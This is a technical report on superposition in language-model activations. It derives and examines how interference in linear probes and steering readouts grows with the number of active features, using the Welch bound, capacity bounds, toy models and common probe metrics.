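# Does Readout Noise Grow With the Number of Active Features? A Test of Superposition for Linear Probes and Steering

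## Features, linear readouts and the noise that superposition predicts

Superposition is the storage of more features than a neural network layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network may store, such as whether a text is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out the hypothesis that later work builds on and showed the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another, so a measurement of one is also affected by the others present on the same input. If this is right, the measurement should become noisier as more features are present.

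### Activations, features and directions

A language model breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. The length of the list is the number of dimensions, d. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 as a typical size. One can picture the list as an arrow in d-dimensional space, and most of what follows is about the angles between such arrows.

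Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function that assigns a number to every input text. The number depends on the text alone, so "this text is in French" has a value whether or not any model has ever processed the text. Let that value be 1 for French texts and 0 for the rest. A feature is active on an input when its value there is not zero. Write m for the number of all features that the network stores and k for the number active on one input, which is the density of that input. (Garg and colleagues use the three letters in these senses. Other papers swap them.)

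A feature direction is the vector that a feature adds to the activations when it is active. On a French question about dogs, the activations would be the French direction plus the question direction plus the dog direction, and so on for whatever else is true of the text. With zᵢ for the value of feature i and aᵢ for its direction, the activations h are

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The features can be arbitrarily complicated. Recognising French takes a lot of computation, but Elhage and colleagues point out that only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear.

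### Reading a feature out and writing one in

Suppose a researcher wants to tell from the activations h alone whether a text is in French. The simplest method is a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by the matching entry of a fixed vector b and adds up the products. The resulting inner product, b · h, estimates the feature's value. A probe is a linear readout fitted to labelled examples. In this case, the researcher records the activations for French and non-French texts and adjusts b (usually with a constant added to the output) until the output is near 1 for the French texts and near 0 for the others.

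The fitted vector need not equal the French direction. For example, in a plane, the French direction might be (1, 0) and the direction for "legal text" about (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. A readout along the French direction returns 1 for French, but it also returns 0.5 for an English contract. The vector (1, −0.58) still returns 1 for French, but returns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the contract. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with "cat" and "happy", and conclude that a feature's readout vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of other features, but that the directions themselves need not be nearly perpendicular to each other. The relevant quantity is therefore the inner product between one feature's readout vector and another feature's direction, which this report calls "overlap".

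Steering changes a model's activations rather than reading them. A researcher adds a steering vector to the activations while the model is working, in order to change what it does next. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) scales a feature's direction by the largest value the feature reaches in a reference corpus and by an adjustable strength, then adds the result at every token. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), steering with a single direction per language, including French, produced output in the target language in up to 90% of cases.

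Those directions came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Its first half turns the activations into a long list of coefficients, nearly all zero, and its second half multiplies each dictionary direction by its coefficient and adds the results. One SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) has about 131,000 entries, of which 114 are active on an average input. To find the entries that go with a language, *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) runs parallel sentences in several languages through the model and ranks the entries by how much their average activity in the target language differs from their average activity in the others. A dictionary entry may or may not be one of the model's own features, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*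 (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the entries "latents" to leave that question open.

An observer can read a feature from a neuron that contributes relatively little to what the model does with that feature. Shi and colleagues review a search for single neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the model's prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

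### Why the directions must overlap

In the 60-degree example, a well-chosen readout avoided the overlap completely because there were only two features in two dimensions. If we added a third feature to the plane, such as "this text is a question", a French readout unaffected by the other two features would have to be perpendicular to both of their directions. Those directions are not parallel, so the only vector in the plane perpendicular to both is zero.

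The same holds in any number of dimensions. The inner products between readout vectors and feature directions form a square table with one row and one column per feature. If the readouts were perfect, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank would be m (none of its rows would be a combination of the rest). But the vectors have only d components, so the rank cannot exceed d. When m is larger than d, either some overlap remains or the readout for some feature always returns zero, however much data the probe is trained on.

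Three features fit most neatly into a plane when their directions are 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in their trained networks, and Shi and colleagues work through it. Let the directions for "French", "question" and "about dogs" have length 1, and read each feature along its own direction. The inner product of any two directions is −½. A French text that is neither a question nor about dogs gives a French reading of 1. An English question gives −½ and an English question about dogs gives −1, although neither text is French. In a French text, one other active feature lowers the French reading from 1 to ½, and both together lower it to 0. Because the three directions sum to zero, a French question about dogs produces exactly the same activations as a text with none of the three features, and no method can tell the two apart.

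Suppose a classifier labels a text "French" whenever the reading exceeds ¼. It fails only on texts that have all three features. If each feature is present on one text in a hundred, independently of the others, such texts turn up once in a million, so storing three features in two dimensions causes very few errors. Features that are rarely active are rarely active together, which is roughly why sparsity, meaning low density, makes overlap tolerable.

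Elhage and colleagues add a second reason, which is that a network can filter out negative readings. A rectifier (ReLU), a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the false readings of −½ and −1 on the English texts into a correct 0. A linear readout has no such filter, so it leaves these errors unchanged.

A space of thousands of dimensions has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does, so individual overlaps can be far smaller than ½. The sum of many small contributions could still spoil a reading.

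### Signal, interference and residual noise

Real activations will not be an exact sum of feature directions, so let ξ stand for whatever the sum leaves out. Number the features so that French is feature 1, and let b be the French readout. Multiplying out gives

b · h = (b · a₁) z₁ + [ (b · a₂) z₂ + … + (b · aₘ) zₘ ] + b · ξ

The first term is the signal, which is the value the researcher wants multiplied by a factor that a well-scaled readout brings close to 1. The bracket is the interference, in which every other feature contributes its value times its overlap with the French readout. Inactive features have value zero, so only the other features active on this text matter. The last term is the residual noise. Shi and colleagues, who give the same decomposition, call the interference cross-talk.

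Where a disturbance is counted depends on the list of features. If the network stores "mentions Quebec" and the researcher's list omits it, that feature's effect on the French reading counts as residual noise. The effect moves into the bracket once the feature is added to the list. Structure that does not fit the one-direction-per-feature format, such as quantities that a model lays out along a curve, stays in the residual.

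Suppose the French readout overlaps with "legal text" by 0.10, with "question" by −0.05 and with "names a city" by 0.08. An English contract then gives a reading of 0.10. Rephrasing it as a question lowers the reading to 0.05, and adding a city name raises it to 0.13. An extra active feature therefore doesn't always increase the error, because contributions of opposite sign cancel. But the typical size of the error over many texts does grow with the number of active features, because these features differ from text to text and their contributions cancel only in part. A post on the forum LessWrong, *some costs of superposition*, compares this growth to a random walk, but describes its own mathematics as "very hand-wavey".

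Superposition predicts that, with the network's weights and the readout held fixed, interference in a linear readout grows, on average over inputs, as more other features are active.

The condition about weights is needed because training can change the feature directions. A network trained on texts with many active features may arrange its features differently from one trained on sparser texts, so comparing the two would mix up the effects of geometry and density. The prediction is also limited to the average because training may arrange features that tend to occur together so that they support each other's readings. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference.

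### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a model "represents French linearly" can mean two things. Linear representation is the claim that activations are a sum of feature directions weighted by feature values, as in the first equation above. Linear accessibility is the claim that a linear readout can recover each feature's value. In Garg and colleagues' formal version, the readout must come within a fixed error of the true value on every input in a specified set. They trace the habit of conflating the two claims to Elhage and colleagues, among others, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues complain that the difference is "routinely overlooked". Superposition is a third claim, that the network stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions, regardless of how they are recovered.

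The smallest example that separates these properties has two features and one dimension. Suppose French adds +1 to the only activation and "computer code" adds −1. The representation is exactly linear. If the features are rare enough, it is also superposed, because a rectifier can recover both by reading a positive activation as French and a negative one as code. This fails only on code with French comments, where the two cancel. But the features are not linearly accessible. If they are independent and equally common, the best linear readout of French explains only half of its variance, and Shi and colleagues show that this remains true however rare the features become. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on French even when the network stores it well.

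A network with fewer features than dimensions can give each feature a perpendicular direction, in which case both linear claims hold without superposition. A successful French probe shows that French is linearly accessible on the texts tested, but not that the rest of the activations decompose into a sum of directions. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things don't establish superposition either, although researchers often take them as a sign of it. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

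### What the prediction is for

Interference has become a common explanation for failures in probes and models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that superposition can make a probe that is perfect on its training distribution fail on new combinations of the same features. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a model's factual errors. They report that the model is more likely to get a fact wrong in a particular language when the vectors for the fact and the language lie close together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extends the idea to inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network.

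This explanation can be given for almost any probe error. Suppose the French probe fires on an English contract. One can always say that some feature of the contract overlaps with the probe, and nobody can rule this out, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. But the error may have other causes. Some of the probe's training labels may have been false, or its French examples may all have come from newspapers. In the second case, the probe could have acquired an overlap with "newspaper prose" even if the network had enough dimensions to represent the features without overlap.

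Blaming superposition for the probe's errors is informative only if the explanation rules out some results, and density offers a possible test. If overlap with other active features is the main source of error, then, with the weights fixed, French readings should scatter more widely on texts with many active features than on texts with few. Equal scatter would count against the explanation, at least if the researcher has good reason to think that the two sets of texts differ in density and are otherwise alike.

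## What the mathematics predicts as more features become active

A test that compares texts of different density needs a prediction of how fast the scatter in the readings should grow with the number of active features. The simplest way to get one is to assume that the network has placed its feature directions at random, with every direction having length 1 and every active feature having strength 1. A readout along the French direction then picks up a small random contribution from each other active feature, and the noise is the sum of these contributions.

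### Why the noise grows with the square root of k

If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the French direction lies along the first axis, the overlap between French and "legal text" is the first component of the legal direction. The squares of a unit vector's d components add up to 1, and for a random direction each square has the same average, so the squared overlap is 1/d on average. An overlap of any given size is as likely to be negative as positive, so the overlap has mean zero and variance 1/d.

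Suppose that s other features are active. Their overlaps with French are independent of one another, so the variances add up to s/d, and the interference has standard deviation √(s/d). On an English text with k active features, all k of them interfere with the French reading. On a French text, French is itself one of the k, which leaves k − 1. The interference therefore has a standard deviation of

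√(k/d) when French is inactive, and √((k − 1)/d) when French is active.

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives the same two variances as upper limits for features whose strength is at most 1.

With 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64, so sixteen active features produce interference of 4/64 = 0.0625 against a signal of 1. Sixty-four produce 0.125, and 256 produce 0.25. The number of active features has to quadruple for the interference to double. Interference is slightly lower when reading an active feature than an inactive one (0.0605 against 0.0625 at k = 16), but the difference is negligible at these densities.

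A trained network's weights are fixed, so the overlap between French and "legal text" is one particular number. The randomness that matters for the test comes from the texts. If each text activates a different small subset of the network's many features, the interference is a sum of k numbers drawn from a long fixed list of overlaps, and its variance is close to k times the variance of the list. For random directions that is again k/d. A nonzero mean overlap would also shift the reading. If all feature directions leaned slightly the same way, so that the average overlap was 0.01, the French reading would drift upwards by 0.16 at k = 16 and by 2.56 at k = 256. This drift grows in proportion to k and soon exceeds the scatter.

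Noise depends on the strength of the active features as well as their number. A feature of strength 3 contributes nine times the variance of a feature of strength 1, so a text with a few strong features may be noisier than a text with many weak ones. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) write the variance as the product of the number of active features, their mean squared strength and the mean squared overlap. They used this approximation to predict the loss of small trained networks with 10,000 features, of which an average of 50 were active per input, and the predictions agreed well with the actual losses.

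The square-root growth also depends on independence or near-independence. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the full distribution of the readings in *The Ball and the Box* for directions whose components are normally distributed. The lengths of such directions are only approximately 1, which raises the variance of an active feature's reading from (k − 1)/d to (k + 1)/d. For a given length of the activation vector, the inactive features' readings follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every inactive feature. This spread is larger when the activation vector is longer, so many readouts are noisier at once on texts with long activation vectors.

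Suppose that residual noise from everything outside the modelled features also scatters the French reading, with a standard deviation of 0.25 and independently of the interference. Variances add, so the total standard deviation at k = 16 is √(0.0625² + 0.25²) = 0.258. It rises to 0.280 at k = 64 and 0.354 at k = 256. Between k = 16 and k = 64 the interference doubles, but the total rises by only about 8%, which a researcher could easily miss or attribute to chance. The interference equals the residual noise only at k = 256.

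The variance is easier to interpret on a plot than the standard deviation, because the total variance, σ² + k/d, is a straight line in k. The intercept, σ², is the variance of the residual noise, and the slope, 1/d, comes from superposition. Knowing only that readings are noisy does not show how much each source contributes.

### How small the overlaps can be

Perhaps a trained network does better than chance and spaces its directions so well that the overlaps are much smaller than 1/√d. For readouts along the feature directions themselves there is a limit to this, which goes back to a 1974 paper by Welch. If m unit vectors share d dimensions and m is larger than d, the mean squared overlap between different vectors is at least

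(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this, and that statement is known as the Welch bound.

Shi and colleagues prove the formula by arranging the inner products of all pairs of directions in a square matrix. The m entries on its diagonal are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, because the vectors have only d components. The sum of all squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least m²/d, because d numbers that add up to m have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of m and dividing by the number of remaining entries, m(m − 1), gives the formula.

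For three directions in a plane, the formula gives (3 − 2)/(2 × 2) = ¼. The 120-degree arrangement has exactly this squared overlap, so no arrangement can do better. In a large network, even the best arrangement barely improves on chance. With 4,096 dimensions and 131,000 features, the size of the large SAE dictionary mentioned earlier, the smallest possible mean squared overlap is 97% of 1/d, so a perfect arrangement would lower the noise by less than 2%. With only twice as many features as dimensions, it could lower the noise by about 30%.

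A network can still do better than the average for particular features, for example by giving French a direction of its own and packing the other features' directions closer together. It can also arrange its directions so that the features with large overlaps rarely occur together.

### The worst case and the typical case

Square-root growth depends on the contributions partly cancelling, which is not guaranteed on a particular text. If μ is the largest overlap, the interference from k features of strength at most 1 can come close to k × μ, which grows in proportion to k.

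With 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the sixteen features that overlap most positively with French have an average overlap of about 0.06. An English text that activated exactly these sixteen would produce a French reading of about 0.98, nearly the same as a French text would, whereas the typical interference from sixteen features is 0.0625.

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a network needs to rule out such accidents. Every feature must be linearly accessible, within an error ε, on all inputs with at most k active features of strength between −1 and 1. They find that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and that nearly as many are necessary.

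The bound k × μ implies that k² log m dimensions suffice. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, the total interference stays below ε whichever k features are active. Random directions can achieve overlaps this small. Garg and colleagues set each entry of a direction to +1/√d or −1/√d by coin flip. The probability that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m² pairs, so when d is somewhat above 4 log m/μ², probably no pair exceeds the limit. Setting μ = ε/k gives k² log m/ε², up to a constant. k is squared because the overlaps have to shrink like 1/k, while extra dimensions shrink them only like 1/√d.

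Choosing better directions would not fix this argument, because the Welch bound keeps μ from falling much below 1/√d when m is at least twice d. But that limits only one method of proof. The readout vectors might differ from the feature directions, or positive and negative overlaps might reliably cancel. Garg and colleagues need a separate argument to rule out these possibilities.

Garg and colleagues start from the table of overlaps between readout vectors and feature directions, whose rank cannot exceed d. A 2003 theorem by Alon shows that a table with diagonal entries close to 1 must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal if its rank is low enough relative to its size. They apply the theorem to every subtable formed by m/(4k + 1) of the features. If d is too small, each of these groups contains a pair whose overlap exceeds ε/k in magnitude. If the features are drawn as points and a line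 joins each such pair, every group of that size contains a line. Turán's theorem in graph theory then gives a minimum number of lines, which is large enough to force one readout to overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k different features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates only those k features shifts the reading by more than ε. d must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

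The same lower bound holds when features are either present or absent and the readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a constant and a rectifier to the readout does not help, because a rectifier never reverses the order of two readings. If some English text gives a higher French reading than some French text, the rectifier cannot correct the error. This is consistent with the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, where the rectifier repaired the errors on most inputs, because Garg and colleagues require success on all inputs.

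A decoder that estimates all features jointly needs far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing long but mostly zero lists of numbers from a few measurements, shows that order k log(m/k) dimensions suffice. The standard decoder picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, including random ones, this recovers the true values exactly. The method is nonlinear because its estimate of one feature depends on which other features are in the same text. If "legal text" is clearly present, the decoder can subtract its effect before estimating the French feature, whereas a fixed French vector has to respond to the legal direction in the same way on every text.

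Vompa arrives at order k log m for plain linear readouts, which looks like a contradiction of the k² result. The calculation fixes a set of active features first and draws the directions at random afterwards. For one feature, the probability that the interference exceeds ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2k), which is the tail of a bell curve with variance k/d. Adding this up over all m features shows that

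d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

is enough to keep every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if there is no residual noise.

The two bounds differ in how many sets of features the readout must handle correctly. Vompa's bound applies to one set chosen without regard to the feature directions. Garg and colleagues' bound applies to all sets at once, and 131,000 features contain more than 10⁶⁸ different sets of sixteen. Covering them all with the same tail formula requires replacing log m with the logarithm of the number of sets, roughly k log(m/k), which gives the second factor of k. The bounds are consistent because a readout can work on 99% of the sets and still fail on more than 10⁶⁶ of them.

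The two sufficient conditions give very different limits for 4,096 dimensions, 131,000 features, an allowed error of half the signal and a 1% chance that the random directions fail. The argument of Garg and colleagues covers every text with up to 4 active features, while Vompa's covers any given set of up to 29. The true limits may be higher in both cases.

The typical case applies to the density test as long as nobody has selected the texts for their effect on the probe, so averages over ordinary texts should follow √k. The k² law matters to someone who needs a guarantee, for example against an attacker who searches for the worst combination of features.

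Vompa checked the bell-curve approximation by simulation. Each trial drew a new set of directions, activated k features at strength 1 and recorded the largest error among the active features and among the inactive ones. Vompa ran 40,000 trials for every combination of k from 2 to 24, four dictionary sizes from 512 to 4,096 features and d from 64 to 512, and tried error limits from 0.1 to 0.9. The comparison included only settings with at least 100 failures, which is a failure rate of at least 0.25%. The predicted rate approached the observed rate as failures became rare. It was less accurate at higher failure rates, as expected, because the prediction adds the probabilities of events that can happen together. The simulation used synthetic vectors without residual noise, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether language models satisfy its assumptions.

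Li and colleagues find the same k log m order for a harder task, in which the network must report for every pair of features whether both are active. When k is small enough compared with m, the task takes between 2 and 16 times k log m dimensions, depending on where the thresholds lie and what counts as success. Keeping the expected number of wrong answers near zero takes more dimensions than making it likely that every answer is right. This is because one unusually large reading corrupts the answers for every pair that contains the feature, so even rare errors of this kind raise the average substantially.

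### Measures that can hide the growth

A researcher could run the experiment correctly on a superposed network and still report no effect, because several common measures of probe quality change little or not at all as more features become active.

The clearest case is R², the share of a feature's variance that a readout explains. Suppose each of the m features is present with probability p, independently of the others. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), so this is the variance of the signal. The interference adds up the contributions of the m − 1 other features, each with the same variance p(1 − p) and a squared overlap of about 1/d. Its variance is (m − 1)p(1 − p)/d. If all features become more frequent together, both quantities rise by the same factor, and the ratio of interference to signal stays at (m − 1)/d. With the best scaling of the readout, the result is

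R² = d / (d + m − 1),

which does not contain p at all.

This explains the ceiling of ½ in the earlier example of French and "computer code" in one dimension. The activation there is the difference of two independent features with equal variance, so each feature accounts for half of the activation's variance. This ceiling on a linear decoder's R² stays the same however often the features occur. Adding a rectifier to the decoder makes R² depend on p, the fraction of texts in which each feature occurs. Shi and colleagues give this R² as 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 when each feature occurs in 1% of texts and 0.89 when each occurs in 10%.

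With 4,096 dimensions and an average density of 64, the probe's readings for French and non-French texts differ by 1 on average and have a standard deviation of 0.125 within each group, so the two groups rarely overlap. Yet with 131,000 features the formula gives an R² of only 0.03, which most people would take as proof that the probe had failed. R² is low because French, like every other feature in this calculation, occurs in only about one text in 2,000, so the small errors on all the other texts add up to far more variance than the French texts contribute.

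The effect reappears if the frequency of French stays constant and only the other features become more common. With French in half of the texts, the signal variance stays at 0.25 and R² falls from 0.98 at k = 16 to 0.94 at k = 64 and 0.80 at k = 256. The two calculations use the same geometry and differ only in whether the signal grows with the noise.

Normalisation also hides the growth. Many networks rescale the activation vector to a fixed length before the next operation; the common method RMSNorm sets the length to √d. The sum of k nearly perpendicular unit vectors has a length of about √k, so rescaling shrinks each feature more as k grows. In 4,096 dimensions the normalised vector has length 64, and the French signal becomes 64/√k, which is 16 at k = 16, 8 at k = 64 and 4 at k = 256. The interference was √k/64 before normalisation and is 1 afterwards in all three cases. Someone who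 measures only the scatter of readings on English texts will therefore see no growth. The loss of quality appears as a shrinking distance between French and English readings. As Vompa points out, the ratio of signal to interference is the same before and after normalisation, so it is safer to report that ratio.

Residual noise makes the normalised signal decline more slowly. If it scatters readings by 0.25 along every direction, it adds 0.0625 × 4,096 = 256 to the squared length of the activations, as much as 256 extra active features would. The signal then falls only from 3.9 at k = 16 to 2.8 at k = 256, while the normalised noise again stays at 1.

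AUC, a third common measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen French text gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen text in another language. The difference between two such readings has mean 1 and variance (2k − 1)/d, so for normally distributed interference the AUC depends only on the ratio of this mean to the standard deviation. At k = 256 the ratio is 2.8, and the AUC is still about 0.998. At k = 64 the AUC differs from 1 only in the ninth decimal place. The noise can quadruple with almost no visible change in AUC, because AUC is already close to 1 once the two groups of readings have separated.

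The table gives the numbers for 4,096 dimensions. Its R² column assumes that half of the texts are French, and only the columns labeled with residual noise include it.

| Active features (k) | Interference | Total with residual noise of 0.25 | R² | Signal after normalisation | Noise after normalisation | AUC | AUC with residual noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.258 | 0.98 | 16 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
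| 64 | 0.125 | 0.280 | 0.94 | 8 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.977 |

Readouts with an AUC of 0.998 for one feature can still be too noisy to list everything a text contains. Suppose a network has 131,000 features, a text activates 256 of them, and we count every feature whose reading exceeds ½ as active. At this density, half the signal is two standard deviations of the noise, so about 2.3% of the inactive features exceed the threshold. That gives roughly 3,000 false detections and 250 correct ones. This is why guarantees for all features at once contain the factor log m, which is not needed for a probe of a single concept.

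### What fitting the probe can change

The calculations above mostly use a tied readout, which lies along the feature direction itself. Researchers often fit probes by least squares, choosing the vector and constant that minimise the average squared error. A fitted readout can lower this error by shrinking its output or by changing direction to pick up less interference, but only the change in direction makes French easier to detect.

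A readout can turn away from interference when the interference is stronger in some directions than in others. The extreme case is a component that all features share. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which every feature direction contains the same large common part, and every readout vector contains a different common part perpendicular to it. Any two feature directions are then nearly parallel, so a tied readout would collect a large positive contribution from every active feature. The constructed readouts still recover all the values, but they are longer relative to the signal they have to pick up, which amplifies any residual noise. Garg and colleagues also show that if readouts and feature directions all have length 1, keeping the errors small requires each readout to lie close to its own feature direction and the directions of different features to be nearly perpendicular.

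Fitting the readout can also reduce interference when a few features are very common. Making the readout perpendicular to the directions of q of them removes their interference completely but uses up q of the d dimensions. If the directions are random, each remaining feature then contributes a variance of 1/(d − q) instead of 1/d, relative to the same signal. In 4,096 dimensions, removing the interference from 1,000 features raises the variance from every other feature by about a third. Total interference still falls if those 1,000 features caused more than 1,000/4,096, or 24%, of it. If all 131,000 features are equally frequent and equally strong, there is nothing to gain, because 1,000 of them cause less than 1% of the interference.

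The limiting case is a tight frame, a set of unit vectors that reaches the minimum in Welch's formula. These vectors cover the space evenly, so if all features are independent and have the same variance, the activations vary equally in every direction. The least-squares readout is therefore the feature direction multiplied by d/m.

The triangle of French, "question" and "about dogs" is a tight frame with d/m = ⅔. Fitting lowers the reading of a French text with no other feature from 1 to ⅔, and the false reading of an English question from −½ to −⅓. (These figures omit the fitted constant, which shifts all readings equally.) The average squared error drops from ½ to ⅓ of a feature's variance. But signal and interference shrink by the same factor, so French texts are as hard to tell from English ones as before. Shi and colleagues show that at any tight frame the fit divides the squared error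 by m/d. For 131,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the error falls by a factor of 32, but the fitted readout returns about 0.03 where the tied readout would return 1. Because French texts are so rare in this population, a readout whose output barely changes has the smallest average error.

Shrinking can also hide some of the effect of density if a researcher fits a new probe at each density. With French in half of the texts, least squares multiplies the tied readout by 0.98 at k = 16 but by 0.80 at k = 256, so the output's scatter at k = 256 is 0.20 instead of 0.25. Dividing the scatter by the distance between the average French and non-French readings removes this distortion.

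When a researcher keeps the fitted readout fixed, the variance of the interference is still k times an average squared overlap, as long as the active features are independent and of equal strength. Only the slope changes, from 1/d to the mean squared overlap between the fitted vector and the features that occur in the test texts.

That slope can be zero even in a superposed network. Suppose that only 500 features other than French vary in the texts used for fitting. In 4,096 dimensions, the readout can be perpendicular to all 500 of their directions, and its variance will then not rise with k on similar texts. The network may also store 130,000 other features whose overlaps with the readout were not reduced by fitting. When the researcher applies the probe to texts that contain those features, the variance will rise with k.

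## How training and co-occurrence change the prediction

The √k law assumes that feature directions are random and that features occur independently. Neither assumption fits a trained network that processes real text, because training adjusts the directions in response to the data, and many features in the data tend to occur together, such as French and mentions of Paris. Depending on how training has arranged the directions, one more active feature may add noise, leave it unchanged or make a reading more accurate.

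### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues replaced texts with lists of m random numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so p sets the average density. A matrix W compresses the list x into d activations, h = Wx, where d is smaller than m. The columns of W are the feature directions. The network then has to rebuild the list from the activations. It reads each feature along its own direction, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero:

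x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss sums the squared errors of all features, each weighted by the feature's fixed importance. Training adjusts only W and b, so the number of stored features and the angles between them are results of the experiment.

Density affects the best solution only when the network has the rectifier. Without it, the network gives the d most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. With it, a network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important when the inputs were dense. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same way.

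Let Lₖ be the average loss on inputs with exactly k active features. The total loss is the sum of the Lₖ, each weighted by the probability of k. With five features and p = 0.1, 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have one, 7% have two and fewer than 1% have three or more, so errors on inputs with more active features have little effect on the directions. On an input with one active feature, the rectifier removes every negative false reading without adding to the loss, and a slightly negative constant removes small positive ones too. Opposite directions therefore add little loss as long as features are rare.

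In a toy network with 30 dimensions and 400 equally important features, the stored features formed small groups (opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons), and each group was perpendicular to the others. Most overlaps were zero and a few were large, unlike the overlaps between random directions. Suppose a network with 4,096 dimensions stored 8,192 features in opposite pairs. The French direction would have an overlap of −1 with one feature and 0 with all the others. If 64 other features are active at random, the opposite feature is among them in about 0.8% of texts and lowers the French reading by 1 in those texts. The other texts show no interference. The standard deviation over all texts is 0.088 and grows like √k, but a researcher who measured only the spread of the middle half of the readings would miss the interference. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly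 a peculiarity of the toy model.

### Density in training and density at test time

Elhage and colleagues trained a new network for every value of p. Later toy-model studies also vary p to set the amount of superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* does so with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeats that design at four levels between 78% and 90% zeros. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, illustrate how overlaps grow as a toy network represents more features per dimension, up to 2.5.

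These results are compatible with the density prediction, which compares different inputs to one network, because the toy experiments compare different networks. Networks trained on denser data have less superposition and therefore less interference. The network that stored two of the five features at right angles has no interference between them, however many features are active. In the pentagon network, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the two corners further away. If we freeze these weights and activate other features at strength 1, the typical linear misreading of an inactive feature rises from 0.61 with one other feature active to 0.82 with two and 1 with all four, consistent with the density prediction.

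Retraining at different densities can show when superposition is beneficial and which arrangement of directions results. Because retraining also changes the readout, it cannot show how a given readout responds to an input with many active features. Varying the inputs to a frozen network shows how large the overlaps are, but not why training produced them. Usually only this second method is practical for a large language model. Both are easy in a toy model, where plotting Lₖ against k for fixed weights would come close to a density test. Elhage and colleagues write out only the terms for zero and one active feature. For inputs with more active features, they note that multiple interferences compound and also affect the active features.

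Retraining at high sparsity carries another risk, because a network that has not finished training can look superposed. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) includes runs with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature can have its own dimension and superposition has no advantage. After 1,500 training steps, 8% of the features looked superposed at 95% sparsity, and 82% did at 99%. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly. A comparison across training densities may therefore partly measure how far each network's training has progressed.

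### The variance when features are correlated

In a frozen network, the effect of co-occurrence follows from a short calculation. Write cⱼ for the overlap between the French readout and feature j, so that the interference is the sum of all the terms cⱼzⱼ. To get its variance, subtract the mean from each zⱼ, square the sum and average over texts. Squaring a sum produces the square of every term and twice the product of every pair:

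Var(interference) = Σⱼ cⱼ² Var(zⱼ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢcⱼ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Independent features have zero covariance, so only the first sum remains and the noise follows the √k law. The covariance is positive for two features that occur together more often than chance and negative for two that tend to exclude each other. If "legal text" and "long sentences" tend to occur together, their covariance adds noise to the French reading when their overlaps with it have the same sign and reduces the noise when the signs differ. These effects are reversed for features that tend to exclude each other.

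Suppose 64 features of strength 1 are active, each with an overlap of size 1/64. If the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel and the typical error is √64/64 = 0.125 of the signal. If all signs are positive, the error is 64/64 = 1.0, so an English text gives the same reading as a French text with no error. If half are positive and half negative, the error is zero. The overlaps have the same size in all three cases, so their sizes alone don't determine the error. If the same 64 features are active on every test text, the error in each of the last two cases is constant across readings, and a test that measures only scatter would miss it.

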